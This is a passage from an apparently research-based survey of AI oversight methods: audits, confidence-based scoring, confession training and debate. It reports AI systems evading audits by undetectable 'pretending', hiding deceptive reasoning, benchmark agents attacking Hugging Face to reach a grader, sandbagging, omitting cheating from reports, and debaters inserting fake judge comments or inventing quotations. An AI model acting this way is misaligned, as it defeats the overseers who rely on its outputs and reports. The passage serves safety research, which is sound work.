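These calculations all assume that an audit has some chance of detecting the exploit. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, consider what happens when it has none. They imagine a company that tests a coding assistant on 1,000 tasks before using it on 10,000. The assistant may have its own aims, which it serves by writing insecure code, and the company will use it only if no test reveals insecure code.

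In one version of the problem, the company recognises every piece of insecure code, but the assistant can't tell tests from real use. An assistant that gains nothing by writing secure code does best by writing insecure code in about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing all the tests, and if it does, it will plant about ten vulnerabilities in real use. Testing limits the damage and has a good chance of exposing the assistant, but it doesn't make complete honesty the best choice.

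They then add a third option, "pretend", which is the action that best serves the assistant's aims among those that carry no risk of detection. Pretending looks the same to the company as complying, but the assistant gains more from it. The assistant will therefore never comply, and will instead sometimes pretend and sometimes write detectably insecure code.

No penalty can change this. An audit flags pretending exactly as often as it flags honest work, so its J for that behaviour is zero, and multiplying zero by any audit rate and penalty still gives zero. Audits can only affect the choice between pretending and more obvious misconduct. Suppose obvious misconduct gains 0.3, pretending gains 0.1, and the audit has a J of 0.6 against the obvious kind, with a penalty of 1. If the developer audits more than a third of outputs, or even all of them, the assistant does better by pretending. The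 audit is worth having if pretending does much less harm than obvious misconduct, but a developer who sees the flagged cases disappear can't tell from the audit whether the assistant has become honest.

Kovařík and colleagues present these as simple models and warn against trusting their results where the assumptions fail. "Pretend" also covers many behaviours, and better auditing tools would make some of them detectable. The example still shows why a developer should spend on widening what an audit can recognise before spending on heavier penalties.

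### Penalties in training

Becker's cheapest policy, rare audits with enormous penalties, may not work on a model trained with GRPO. The algorithm calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the standard deviation, which a huge penalty also increases. If one attempt in a group of eight gets a penalty far larger than the other differences in score, that attempt's advantage is about −2.65 whether the penalty is 100 or 1,000,000.

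This limits deterrence. Suppose four of the eight attempts use an exploit that scores slightly more than the four honest ones. If the audit catches none of them, each exploit gets an advantage of +1 and each honest attempt gets −1, however small the difference in score. If the audit catches one and the penalty is enormous, the caught attempt gets −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each, including the three exploits that escaped. The four exploits then average −0.38, so it takes between two and three groups with one catch to cancel out a group with none. Allowing for groups with several catches, the exploit continues to gain until the audit catches about a quarter of its uses, and no increase in the penalty can lower that share.

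The figure of a quarter applies to this mixture and group size when there are no false alarms. Versions of the algorithm that skip the division don't have this limit, but a rare, enormous penalty can then cause a very large, erratic change in the model.

### Belief in an audit

A person deciding whether to break the law acts on a belief about the risk of being caught. A model in training needs no such belief, because the algorithm applies the penalties that actually occur. But a deployed agent may act on a belief it formed from reading about its evaluator, and that belief may be wrong.

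In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) analyses the published records. The agents were taking a security benchmark, and about 1,200 of them had found a shared message board. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read in the benchmark's paper that a second check would examine how each answer was obtained, and they expected it to reject theirs. The grader OpenAI was running had no such check. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 wanted access to the grader or information about it.

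In Graber's model, agents attack only if their confidence that the check exists is above a threshold. The threshold is higher when attacking seems riskier, and lower when an attack could do more to alter the records the check would use. Believing that the check exists makes an attack more attractive, because agents that expect no check can simply submit their improper answers.

Two features of the incident help explain why belief in an audit, which normally deters cheating, had the opposite effect. The agents thought they might be able to influence the audit, whereas the condition for honesty to be the better choice assumes a fixed detection rate. And most of them probably couldn't have succeeded honestly. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any AI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. An audit can make cheating less rewarding than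 honest work, but an agent that gains nothing from honest work may look for a way around the audit. Graber built the model to fit this one incident, so it can't show how often belief in an audit has this effect.

### Detection that falls as the model learns

An audit's detection rate may fall during training, even if it starts out good. Agarwal and colleagues warn that all of an audit's error rates can drift as the models adapt. Kovařík and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that was penalised for showing deceptive reasoning and eventually learned to hide the signs of it while continuing the behaviour.

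This can happen without any planning, just as training on human approval can leave behind the errors that reviewers overlook. Suppose a model uses two versions of an exploit, each of which gains 0.2. The audit covers half of all outputs, imposes a penalty of 1, and has a false-alarm rate of 10%. It detects 90% of the obvious version and 10% of the subtle one. Three-quarters of the model's exploits are obvious, so the average detection rate is 70%. On average, exploits earn 0.1 less than honest work, so the developer's condition for deterrence appears to hold.

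But the obvious version earns 0.2 less than honest work, while the subtle version earns 0.2 more. Training therefore removes the obvious version and strengthens the subtle one, and detection falls towards 10%. The condition has to hold for every exploit the model can find, because an average over today's exploits can hide the one that will spread.

The change won't show up in the audit's records, because missed exploits are recorded as honest work. Measuring the detection rate requires cases where someone already knows whether the model used an exploit. Developers can create some by planting exploits whose use a program can recognise, as researchers have done in puzzle games and command-line tasks. They can then count how many of the model's uses the audit catches. This works only for the kinds of exploit they think to plant.

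## Paying a model to report its own errors and doubts

A developer can try to reward a model more for admitting a doubt or a fault than for hiding it, instead of relying on an audit to uncover what the model did not disclose. For doubts, this means changing how graders score answers. For misconduct, OpenAI has tried a separate reward for confessing.

### Why guessing pays

Right-or-wrong grading gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". A model that doesn't know someone's birthday and names a random date will be right about once in 365 tries, so on average it scores slightly more than if it admits ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare the model to a student who guesses in an exam. They prove that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes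 about the answer.

The grader in this example makes no mistakes, since it marks every wrong date wrong. Guessing is the better strategy only because the grader penalizes a wrong answer no more than an honest admission of not knowing.

Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave a little. Such scoring can favour the less reliable of two models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

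### A score that depends on confidence

The remedy is an old one from human exams, which is to take points off for wrong answers. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the grader gives:

- 1 point for a right answer
- −t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer
- 0 points for abstaining

If q is the model's chance of being right, answering earns on average:

q − (1 − q) × t ÷ (1 − t) = (q − t) ÷ (1 − t)

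The expected score from answering is positive when q is above t and negative when q is below it. With t at 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) At 60% confidence, a model's expected score from answering is 0.6 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6 points, so it does better to abstain.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
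| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

Giving t points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentive, since it only shifts and rescales the scores. Kalai and colleagues' own addition is to state the scoring rule in the question. A wrong guess about how much weight a lift can carry matters more than one about an acronym, and a model that knows the penalty can adjust how readily it guesses.

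### Do models follow the rule?

Existing models follow a stated scoring rule only loosely. In the *Nature* study, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with different penalties for wrong answers. All four abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 every model's average score was below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

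The study also tested whether stating the rule would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces errors. In this method, each model answered twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who wanted a high score would have rejected it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models showed the same pattern.

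*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) had found even less response to penalties. Eleven leading models almost never abstained when told that they would lose from 1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. The choice of questions may explain part of the difference from the *Nature* results. One of the three question sets was grade-school mathematics, where a strong model should answer nearly every question when penalties are low. But at high penalties, the models' average scores also fell below what they would have scored by always abstaining.

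An early attempt to train a model on the rule failed. The model received a different threshold with each question and learned to ignore it. He, He and colleagues (2026) trace much of the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. This division also limits the effect of heavy penalties in audits. In a group of eight attempts with six wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point or 9. Most groups contained only one or two different scores, so the size of the penalty rarely affected what the model learned.

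He and colleagues dropped the division. In the same group, an abstention now gets +0.75 when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point and +6.75 when it is 9. But questions with very high thresholds could now dominate training, so the team gradually scaled down all the scores on those questions. This doesn't change the break-even point, because every score for a question is scaled by the same factor.

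As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the resulting 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. The shortfall was worst on obscure facts. On a version of SimpleQA where the model could answer about 5% of the questions, its accuracy missed the requested level by 38 percentage points on average, hardly better than the 39 points for a model trained on right-or-wrong scores. A scoring rule can reward a model for using information about its own reliability, but the model seems to have had very little such information on these questions.

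### When "I don't know" pays too well

A model that says "I don't know" always earns the reward for saying so, because no grader can check whether it really didn't know. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on grade-school mathematics problems, about 70% of which it could solve. By their rule, the model should keep answering as long as the reward for "I don't know" is less than 70% of the reward for a right answer. When the reward for "I don't know" was clearly above that level, the model largely stopped answering, even on problems it could have solved.

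A penalty for wrong answers can have the same effect. If a model is right 30% of the time and can't yet tell which answers are right, it loses points on average by answering whenever the confidence threshold is above 30%. It learns to abstain, and once every attempt in a group abstains, the scores are all equal and learning stops. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this collapse and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. The proposal is right about which behaviour scores best, but a model in training may stop attempting answers before it becomes accurate enough to gain from them.

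### A wrong answer key

The confidence rule assumes that the grader knows the right answer. If the grader makes only random errors, the effect is to move the threshold. With J as before, answering pays when:

chance of being right > (t − false positive rate) ÷ J

If a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, a stated confidence threshold of 75% becomes an actual one of about 76%. A grader that accepts every right answer but also half of the wrong ones lowers it to 50%. If the grader approves more than 75% of confident bluffs, the model always scores better on average by answering, however unsure it is. This could easily happen with AI judges, some of which approved most wrong answers that began with a stock phrase.

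A developer who knows both error rates can correct for random errors. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates the rates from a small set of checked examples and uses them to adjust the rewards. This raised one small model's accuracy on programming problems from 9.0% to 10.5%.

No such correction helps when the answer key contains a mistake that the model can predict. Suppose a model thinks there is a 90% chance that the key to a history question repeats a popular myth. With the threshold t at 75%, repeating the myth scores 0.9 − (0.1 × 3) = +0.6 on average, while the true answer scores 0.1 − (0.9 × 3) = −2.6. Under right-or-wrong grading, the true answer would average 0.1. The penalty that discourages bluffing also discourages contradicting the key, because the threshold applies to the model's chance of matching the key. The same incentive favours a reporter that says what people would believe.

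### When admitting failure earns nothing

A model that does a task badly can say so, but most training doesn't reward it for this. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied what happens to these admissions under such training. They taught a small Qwen model to admit when it had failed a number puzzle, then trained 20 copies of it in the same way, rewarding only correct solutions. The 20 models solved similar shares of the puzzles, from 34% to 49%, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

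After training, ten of the 20 models admitted failure more often than the starting model, and ten less often. The reward largely didn't determine how often a model admitted failure, so tiny random differences between runs could decide it. When Feng and colleagues saved one model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times, the admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%. They also found signs that training pushed against honesty. Admissions occur in failed attempts, which get negative advantages whenever another attempt in the group succeeds, so the admission becomes less likely along with the failed solution. Shielding admissions from this push made them more common in a small pilot, but the rates still varied widely between runs.

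The experiments used small models and artificial tasks, and some other model families varied much less. But larger models also disclose problems inconsistently. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 cases in which agents from five models had cheated. The agent's report at least partly disclosed the problem in 55% of them. In 34%, the agent recognised the conflict with the specification in its reasoning, but left this out of its report or implied that the code complied.

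Rewarding admissions directly can restore them, but only while the model still makes some. Feng and colleagues instead penalise the model for diverging from its starting version, but only on failed attempts. In the small model, this more than halved the variation between runs, though the model solved somewhat fewer puzzles. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it also cut the share of failures that the model falsely claimed as successes from 27% to 14%.

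### A separate reward for confessing

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to report their own errors and doubts. After the model answers, a system message asks for a confession, in which the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or hard judgement calls. A second reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the usual reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a test and admits it therefore keeps the reward for passing and earns another for the admission.

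OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, invented facts, rule-breaking and scheming. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of runs. The proportion of misconduct that went unreported depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be a tenth if the model misbehaved in 44% of runs and half if it misbehaved in 8.8%. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed.

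False confessions matter too, because a model that always confessed would hide nothing, but its confessions would be useless. OpenAI's reward tries to prevent this by scoring the accuracy of the whole assessment. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the OpenAI team, reports that training changed little when the model had behaved well, since it seldom accused itself even before training. Other models may be less reliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B, which had no confession training, admitted to four traits that nobody had trained into it on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%.

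When the model had misbehaved, training made explicit admissions much more common. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, in which the model was told it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures to confess on this test, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit.

Confession training rewards the confession separately from the answer, but the same model produces both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that this training changes the weights that also produce the model's ordinary answers, so it could affect those answers too. The paper's own method puts the honest reporting in an add-on that is switched off while the model does its main work.

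### The path of least resistance

The judge of the confessions makes mistakes like any other evaluator, so the model might learn to fool it too. Barak and colleagues answer that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to get the judge's approval. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem honestly and a 50% chance of passing by a trick, so cheating has the higher expected reward. When the model is then asked to confess, it might again have a 50% chance of fooling the judge by denying everything. But it can easily explain how it cheated, and if the judge accepts that explanation more than half the time, confessing has a higher expected reward than denying.

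The comparison can be written as a condition. If an accepted confession earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, honesty pays when:

chance that the judge rejects a false denial > chance that the judge rejects a true admission

The judge's J for confessions is the difference between the two. It can be high even when the judge grades the original task poorly, because a confession shows the judge where the fault is.

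OpenAI tested this by training a model to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, using a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words, and the judge became worse at spotting violations. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model was admitting nearly all its violations. When a confession names a sentence with the wrong number of words, even a weak judge only has to check that sentence.

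The argument also assumes that admitting a trick doesn't reduce the model's other rewards. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of true admissions and 50% of false denials, so that admitting a trick earns 0.4 more on average than denying it. If the developer then deducts 0.5 from the main reward of every model that confesses, denial earns more. Developers can still use confessions to find and close loopholes in their tests without penalizing models for confessing.

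### Faults that a human would not see

The word-counting experiment is a favourable case for confession training, because the judge could see the fault as soon as the confession pointed it out. Critics worry that a capable system might tamper with a measurement so subtly that a person looking at the result would see nothing wrong. When asked to confess, it could report that everything is fine, as that person would. The judge would have to find the tampering to reject that answer, which is as hard as checking the original work.

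In such a case the condition can easily fail. Suppose the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering on its own, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding a truthful account of it and marking that account inaccurate. The judge would then approve "This is fine" 99.9% of the time and the truth 95% of the time. A confession that admits a few trivial faults but omits the tampering would probably do as well as a complete denial, and would look more candid. As with audits, honesty has to earn more reward than concealment for each kind of misconduct separately, so a model can confess often on average and still never admit the subtlest kind.

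One option for developers is to add a bonus for accurately confessing something serious. In the example, a bonus of just over 5% of the ordinary reward is enough to make telling the truth the higher-reward choice. If the judge understands the explanation only one time in five, the bonus has to be about four times the ordinary reward. A judge that sometimes accepts false confessions would then reward them heavily.

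Developers can also give the judge more computing time than the model had, or plant opportunities to cheat. The judge can then recognise a false denial even when the cheating would have fooled a judge without these advantages. Planted cases therefore reward honesty about hard-to-see faults. Whether the model reports other faults as honestly depends on what it learns from these cases and whether it can tell that they were planted.

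Another argument for confessions is that a model that can't predict exactly which denials will succeed may do better to confess everything than to risk a failed denial. This should help most with current systems and obvious tricks. The argument weakens as models get better at predicting what their judges will miss.

### When a truthful report is easier to check than the work

A report of a fault is easier to check than a report of success. A judge can confirm that a program has a bug by finding one input on which it fails, but to confirm that it has no bugs, the judge would have to rule out failure on every possible input.

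Bottman and Oblomkov built an experiment around this difference. A model labelled a Python function either "correct", with no evidence, or "buggy", with an input meant to make it fail. A program checked the input. "Correct" always earned a fixed reward, even for a buggy function, to imitate tests that had missed the bug. On buggy functions, one small coding model produced a valid input 73.5% of the time at the start. By the simple rule, honesty about bugs then earns more if the reward for a valid input is more than 1.36 times the reward for "correct" (1 ÷ 0.735). In seven sets of experiments, including the mathematics problems described above, no run above the corresponding threshold ended in collapse.

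Some runs just below the threshold also recovered, because practice made the models better at supplying evidence before they stopped trying. In experiments with logic puzzles, a model that started with a generous reward stayed at least 67% honest after the reward was cut, while the same model trained at the lower reward from the start was at most 47% honest. But when reporting a bug earned on average three times as much as saying "correct", two coding models called about half of all correct functions buggy. The habit of reporting bugs had spread to correct functions, even though these false reports never earned anything, since no input can expose a bug that isn't there.

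A truthful report is easiest to check when it names a specific fault and includes evidence that the judge can reproduce. In the date-sorting task, a model might confess that its function works only on the five lists in the test file. The judge can confirm this by trying a sixth list, without reading the code. A single test can't confirm a report that the function handles every date correctly. The model also has to have detected the fault, which is why honest confusion accounts for so many missed confessions. Finally, the request has to cover the fault. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer the questions in a confession form truthfully and still not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

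Research conclusions are harder to check than date-sorting functions because a judge often has no quick test to run. If a model reports that its experiment shows a future system to be safe and that it found no flaws in the argument, the judge has to assess the argument to check the report. But the judge may still be able to check a confession about how the model did the work. If the model admits that it ran twelve analyses and reported only the favourable one, the judge can find the other eleven in the logs.

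## Debate before a judge with systematic errors

A confession points the judge to a fault, but it has to come from the model that committed the fault. In debate, an opponent points out the faults instead. Two AI models take opposite sides on a question, each tries to expose errors in the other's case, and a judge who may know much less than either of them picks the winner. Debate is zero-sum, so neither model gains by letting the other's mistakes pass. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018 for supervising work too complex for people to check in full.

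### A debate over a code change

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate over a large change to a program. The coding model says the change works, and the reviewing model objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes a single step, where the function relies on a software library. When the coder cites the library's documentation, the reviewer answers that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge can settle this by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

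Suppose the judge always gets the last question right. If the change contains a bug, any defence of it includes a false step, and the reviewer can keep challenging that step until the judge sees the error. If the change works, the coder can answer every challenge truthfully, and the reviewer loses no matter what it argues. So the coder earns the most by submitting code that works.

Suppose judges assume that production systems run the documented version. A coder whose change fails only on the production version can cite the documentation and win, even though the reviewer's objection is true. If judges instead wrongly distrusted a reliable library, the reviewer could defeat working code by disputing any step that used it. Both debaters influence which question the judge answers, so a blind spot covering 1% of the questions people normally meet could decide far more than 1% of debates.

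Random errors do much less harm than systematic ones, as in ordinary training. A judge who is wrong at random 10% of the time still lets the honest side win 90% of debates.

### How much error a debate can tolerate

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) models the human judge as an oracle, a function that takes a question and returns an answer, which may differ each time. A complete check of a claim would put every relevant question to the oracle and combine the answers. Debate is a shortcut for that check, so it is safe only if the complete check would be safe. Asking the same question repeatedly averages out noise but not systematic error. If people are systematically wrong about a question, the check has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

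Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, and that nobody knows which ones. In his protocol, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may replace the human answers to a set of questions that makes up no more than ε of the total. If Alice's case for a false claim relies on human mistakes, Bob can correct them. If her claim is true, she needs an argument that still holds after any replacements Bob may make. Given unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice wins exactly when such an argument exists.

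Some true claims will lose under this rule, because Bob can overturn any argument that rests on a single human answer. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, suspected this might happen often. The questions relevant to any one claim are a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob might be able to mark them all. Irving did not address this point in his reply.

It also matters which questions ε is a share of. Irving warns that trained debaters may steer judges towards strange questions that people rarely encounter. If ε is a share of ordinary questions, Bob's allowance might cover nearly everything that comes up in debates, and Alice could hardly ever win. If ε is instead a share of the questions that come up in debates, people may be wrong about many more of them than ε allows.

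Wei Dai also asked how anyone could choose ε when many of the questions have no known answers to check people's answers against. Irving suggested two approaches. If larger teams with more expertise and time give better answers, developers can use those answers to estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong, provided they know which questions to sample. Otherwise, they can raise ε until debate stops being useful for the task, then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that the second approach "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate at which debate is still useful, which may be smaller than the judges' real error rate.

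### False steps that nobody can find

An honest debater can lose even with a perfect judge if it can't find the false step in the opponent's argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem and credit its discovery to Barnes, who described it in 2020 after it had appeared in experiments.

Alice and Bob debate whether a very large number is prime. It is the product of two primes, and a quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is believed to be far harder. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and asserts of each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these assertions is false, but neither knows which. Bob has to challenge one and will probably pick a true one. Even if he picks a false one, Alice can divide that range into ten smaller ranges.

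In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, divides the claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely each part is to be true, so he doesn't have to locate the flaw. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She earns reward in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she names its direction correctly. If one part in ten is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true part, where Bob is only 10 percentage points off. If she obfuscates again in the next round, Bob's error shrinks to about 1 point. Human judgement is used only in the last round.

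Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about this game:

- An honest prover wins on average against any estimator, provided it can answer all the sub-questions and its argument is stable.
- For any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low, using a comparable amount of computing. This holds even if the prover's argument is unstable.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts create only a small doubt about its conclusion. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies have favourable results, and two-thirds do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this conclusion. If each favourable study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, and the stability parameter ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies are favourable, a single error overturns the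 conclusion, and ρ is 50.

A correct argument loses if it depends too precisely on many uncertain judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because they think people should distrust any such argument. An earlier version of their paper had a mistake in the definition of stability that invalidated the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the definition.

The guarantee has practical limits. The estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover's, and it wins only on average over many questions. The bound on the estimator's extra work includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts at each step. That factor is 128 for two parts and about 10.7 billion for ten.

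*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer protocol that removes the first two limits. Alice states which parts of the argument are true, and Bob either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors or picks a part to dispute. If Alice lies about the drug, at least a quarter of the studies she calls favourable are not, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a wrongly labelled study at random. After three levels, the chance is at least 1 in 64, and repeating the game about 190 times would expose the lie with 95% probability. If each level had 99 parts, checking everything would take nearly a million judgements. Honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters on every question. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement purely as a source of answers can do fundamentally better.

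Neither proof protects against systematic errors by the judge, because both assume the human's answers are correct. If people can't recognise a certain statistical flaw, and every unsound drug study has it, Bob can pick as many studies as the rules allow and the judge will approve them all. Irving hoped to combine the allowance for human error with this kind of protocol, but was not confident it would work.

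### Judges who defer to the model

In prominent experiments from 2023 and 2024, judges answered questions about a story they could not read, while the debaters could quote from it. Debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that this advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage, so some of it probably came from the debaters supplying evidence. A 2024 study found smaller gains on mathematics, coding and logic problems, where nothing was hidden from the judge.

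Debate's results also depend on the baseline it is compared with. Many studies assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who trusted it did badly. Real models are usually right, so agreeing with them is a much harder strategy to beat. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges do better than with a leading model that argued for the answer it believed.

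Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 study that did not involve debate. In it, people who could chat with a model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model could alone. On factual questions, people who ended up right had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who ended up wrong (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and those who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

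An invented example shows how this could produce the reported gain. A person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions. The model gets 70 right, including 30 of those 40. The person answers the 40 they know and accepts the model's answers to the other 60, of which 40 are right, so together they score 80 without the person judging any arguments. The gain disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. This explanation doesn't cover the study's other task, questions about long stories, where the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy.

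Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with older models. In the first, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 about difficult two-choice questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people using it were right 69% of the time. People who also saw a short argument for each answer reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

In the second experiment, 106 people answered 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received research guidance from the model. Their accuracy was 73% with guidance and 74% without. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, often because they found nothing that contradicted it. Neither experiment tested a full debate,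 but a debate judge who knows which answer a trusted model prefers could have the same bias.

Even a correct verdict doesn't show that the judge understood the argument. *FindTheFlaws*, a companion paper (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), presents a collection of solutions in which experts had identified the errors. The best model found the error in 77% of flawed arguments about Python programs. When the argument reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons, the best result was 40%, and a human expert scored 26%. A judge who rewards such arguments teaches debaters to use bad reasoning that could later support a false claim.

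### Debates judged in 2026

Newer experiments with full debates are more encouraging for human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate an unfamiliar technology, one arguing for a true statement about it and the other for a false one. The study included 507 people, about half of whom started with a mistaken belief about the topic.

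| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for consultancy and Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Before the debates, people chose the false statement more often than the true one, so a model trained on their choices would have received more reward for defending falsehoods. After the debates, the truthful debater won 57.6% of the time and the other 42.4%, so J was about 0.15 and people's choices weakly favoured the truth.

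Voting helped human judges, but discussion among AI judges sometimes made them less accurate. In panels of three copies of the same model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 25.8% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. Forcing identical judges to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%.

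Irving's oracle answers a question the same way however the debaters present it, but presentation can sway real judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 people debates about who was guilty in a detective story. One side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an emphasis on the first information given. These tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (uncertainty range 2.9 to 14.2). If the liar alone used them, a shift that large would be enough to cancel the truthful debater's lead in Carro and colleagues' study.

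The experiment may exaggerate what ordinary rhetoric can do, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates that had swayed at least one AI judge. They also told the models to use the tactics, so the result doesn't show that training would lead models to use them. The effects might cancel out if both sides used the same tactic, which the researchers did not test.

People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That difference may come from the stories rather than the order, since the truthful side always went first in two of the four stories and second in the other two. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found an advantage for the second speaker. It also found that when models could choose a side on subjective questions, they tended to pick the one that suited the judge's described personality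 over the one they had favoured beforehand.

### Training models to debate

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate changes what a model learns. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution. The solver's reward was its share of the judge's eight votes, and the critic received the rest.

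Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training nearly all its solutions contained them. With a critic, the judge stayed about as accurate as before and the solver kept its gains. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Keeping the gains matters more than the 2-point difference in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

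The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it earned reward only by winning votes away from the solver. It did not become honest, and late in training it rarely conceded. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but also left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more accurate.

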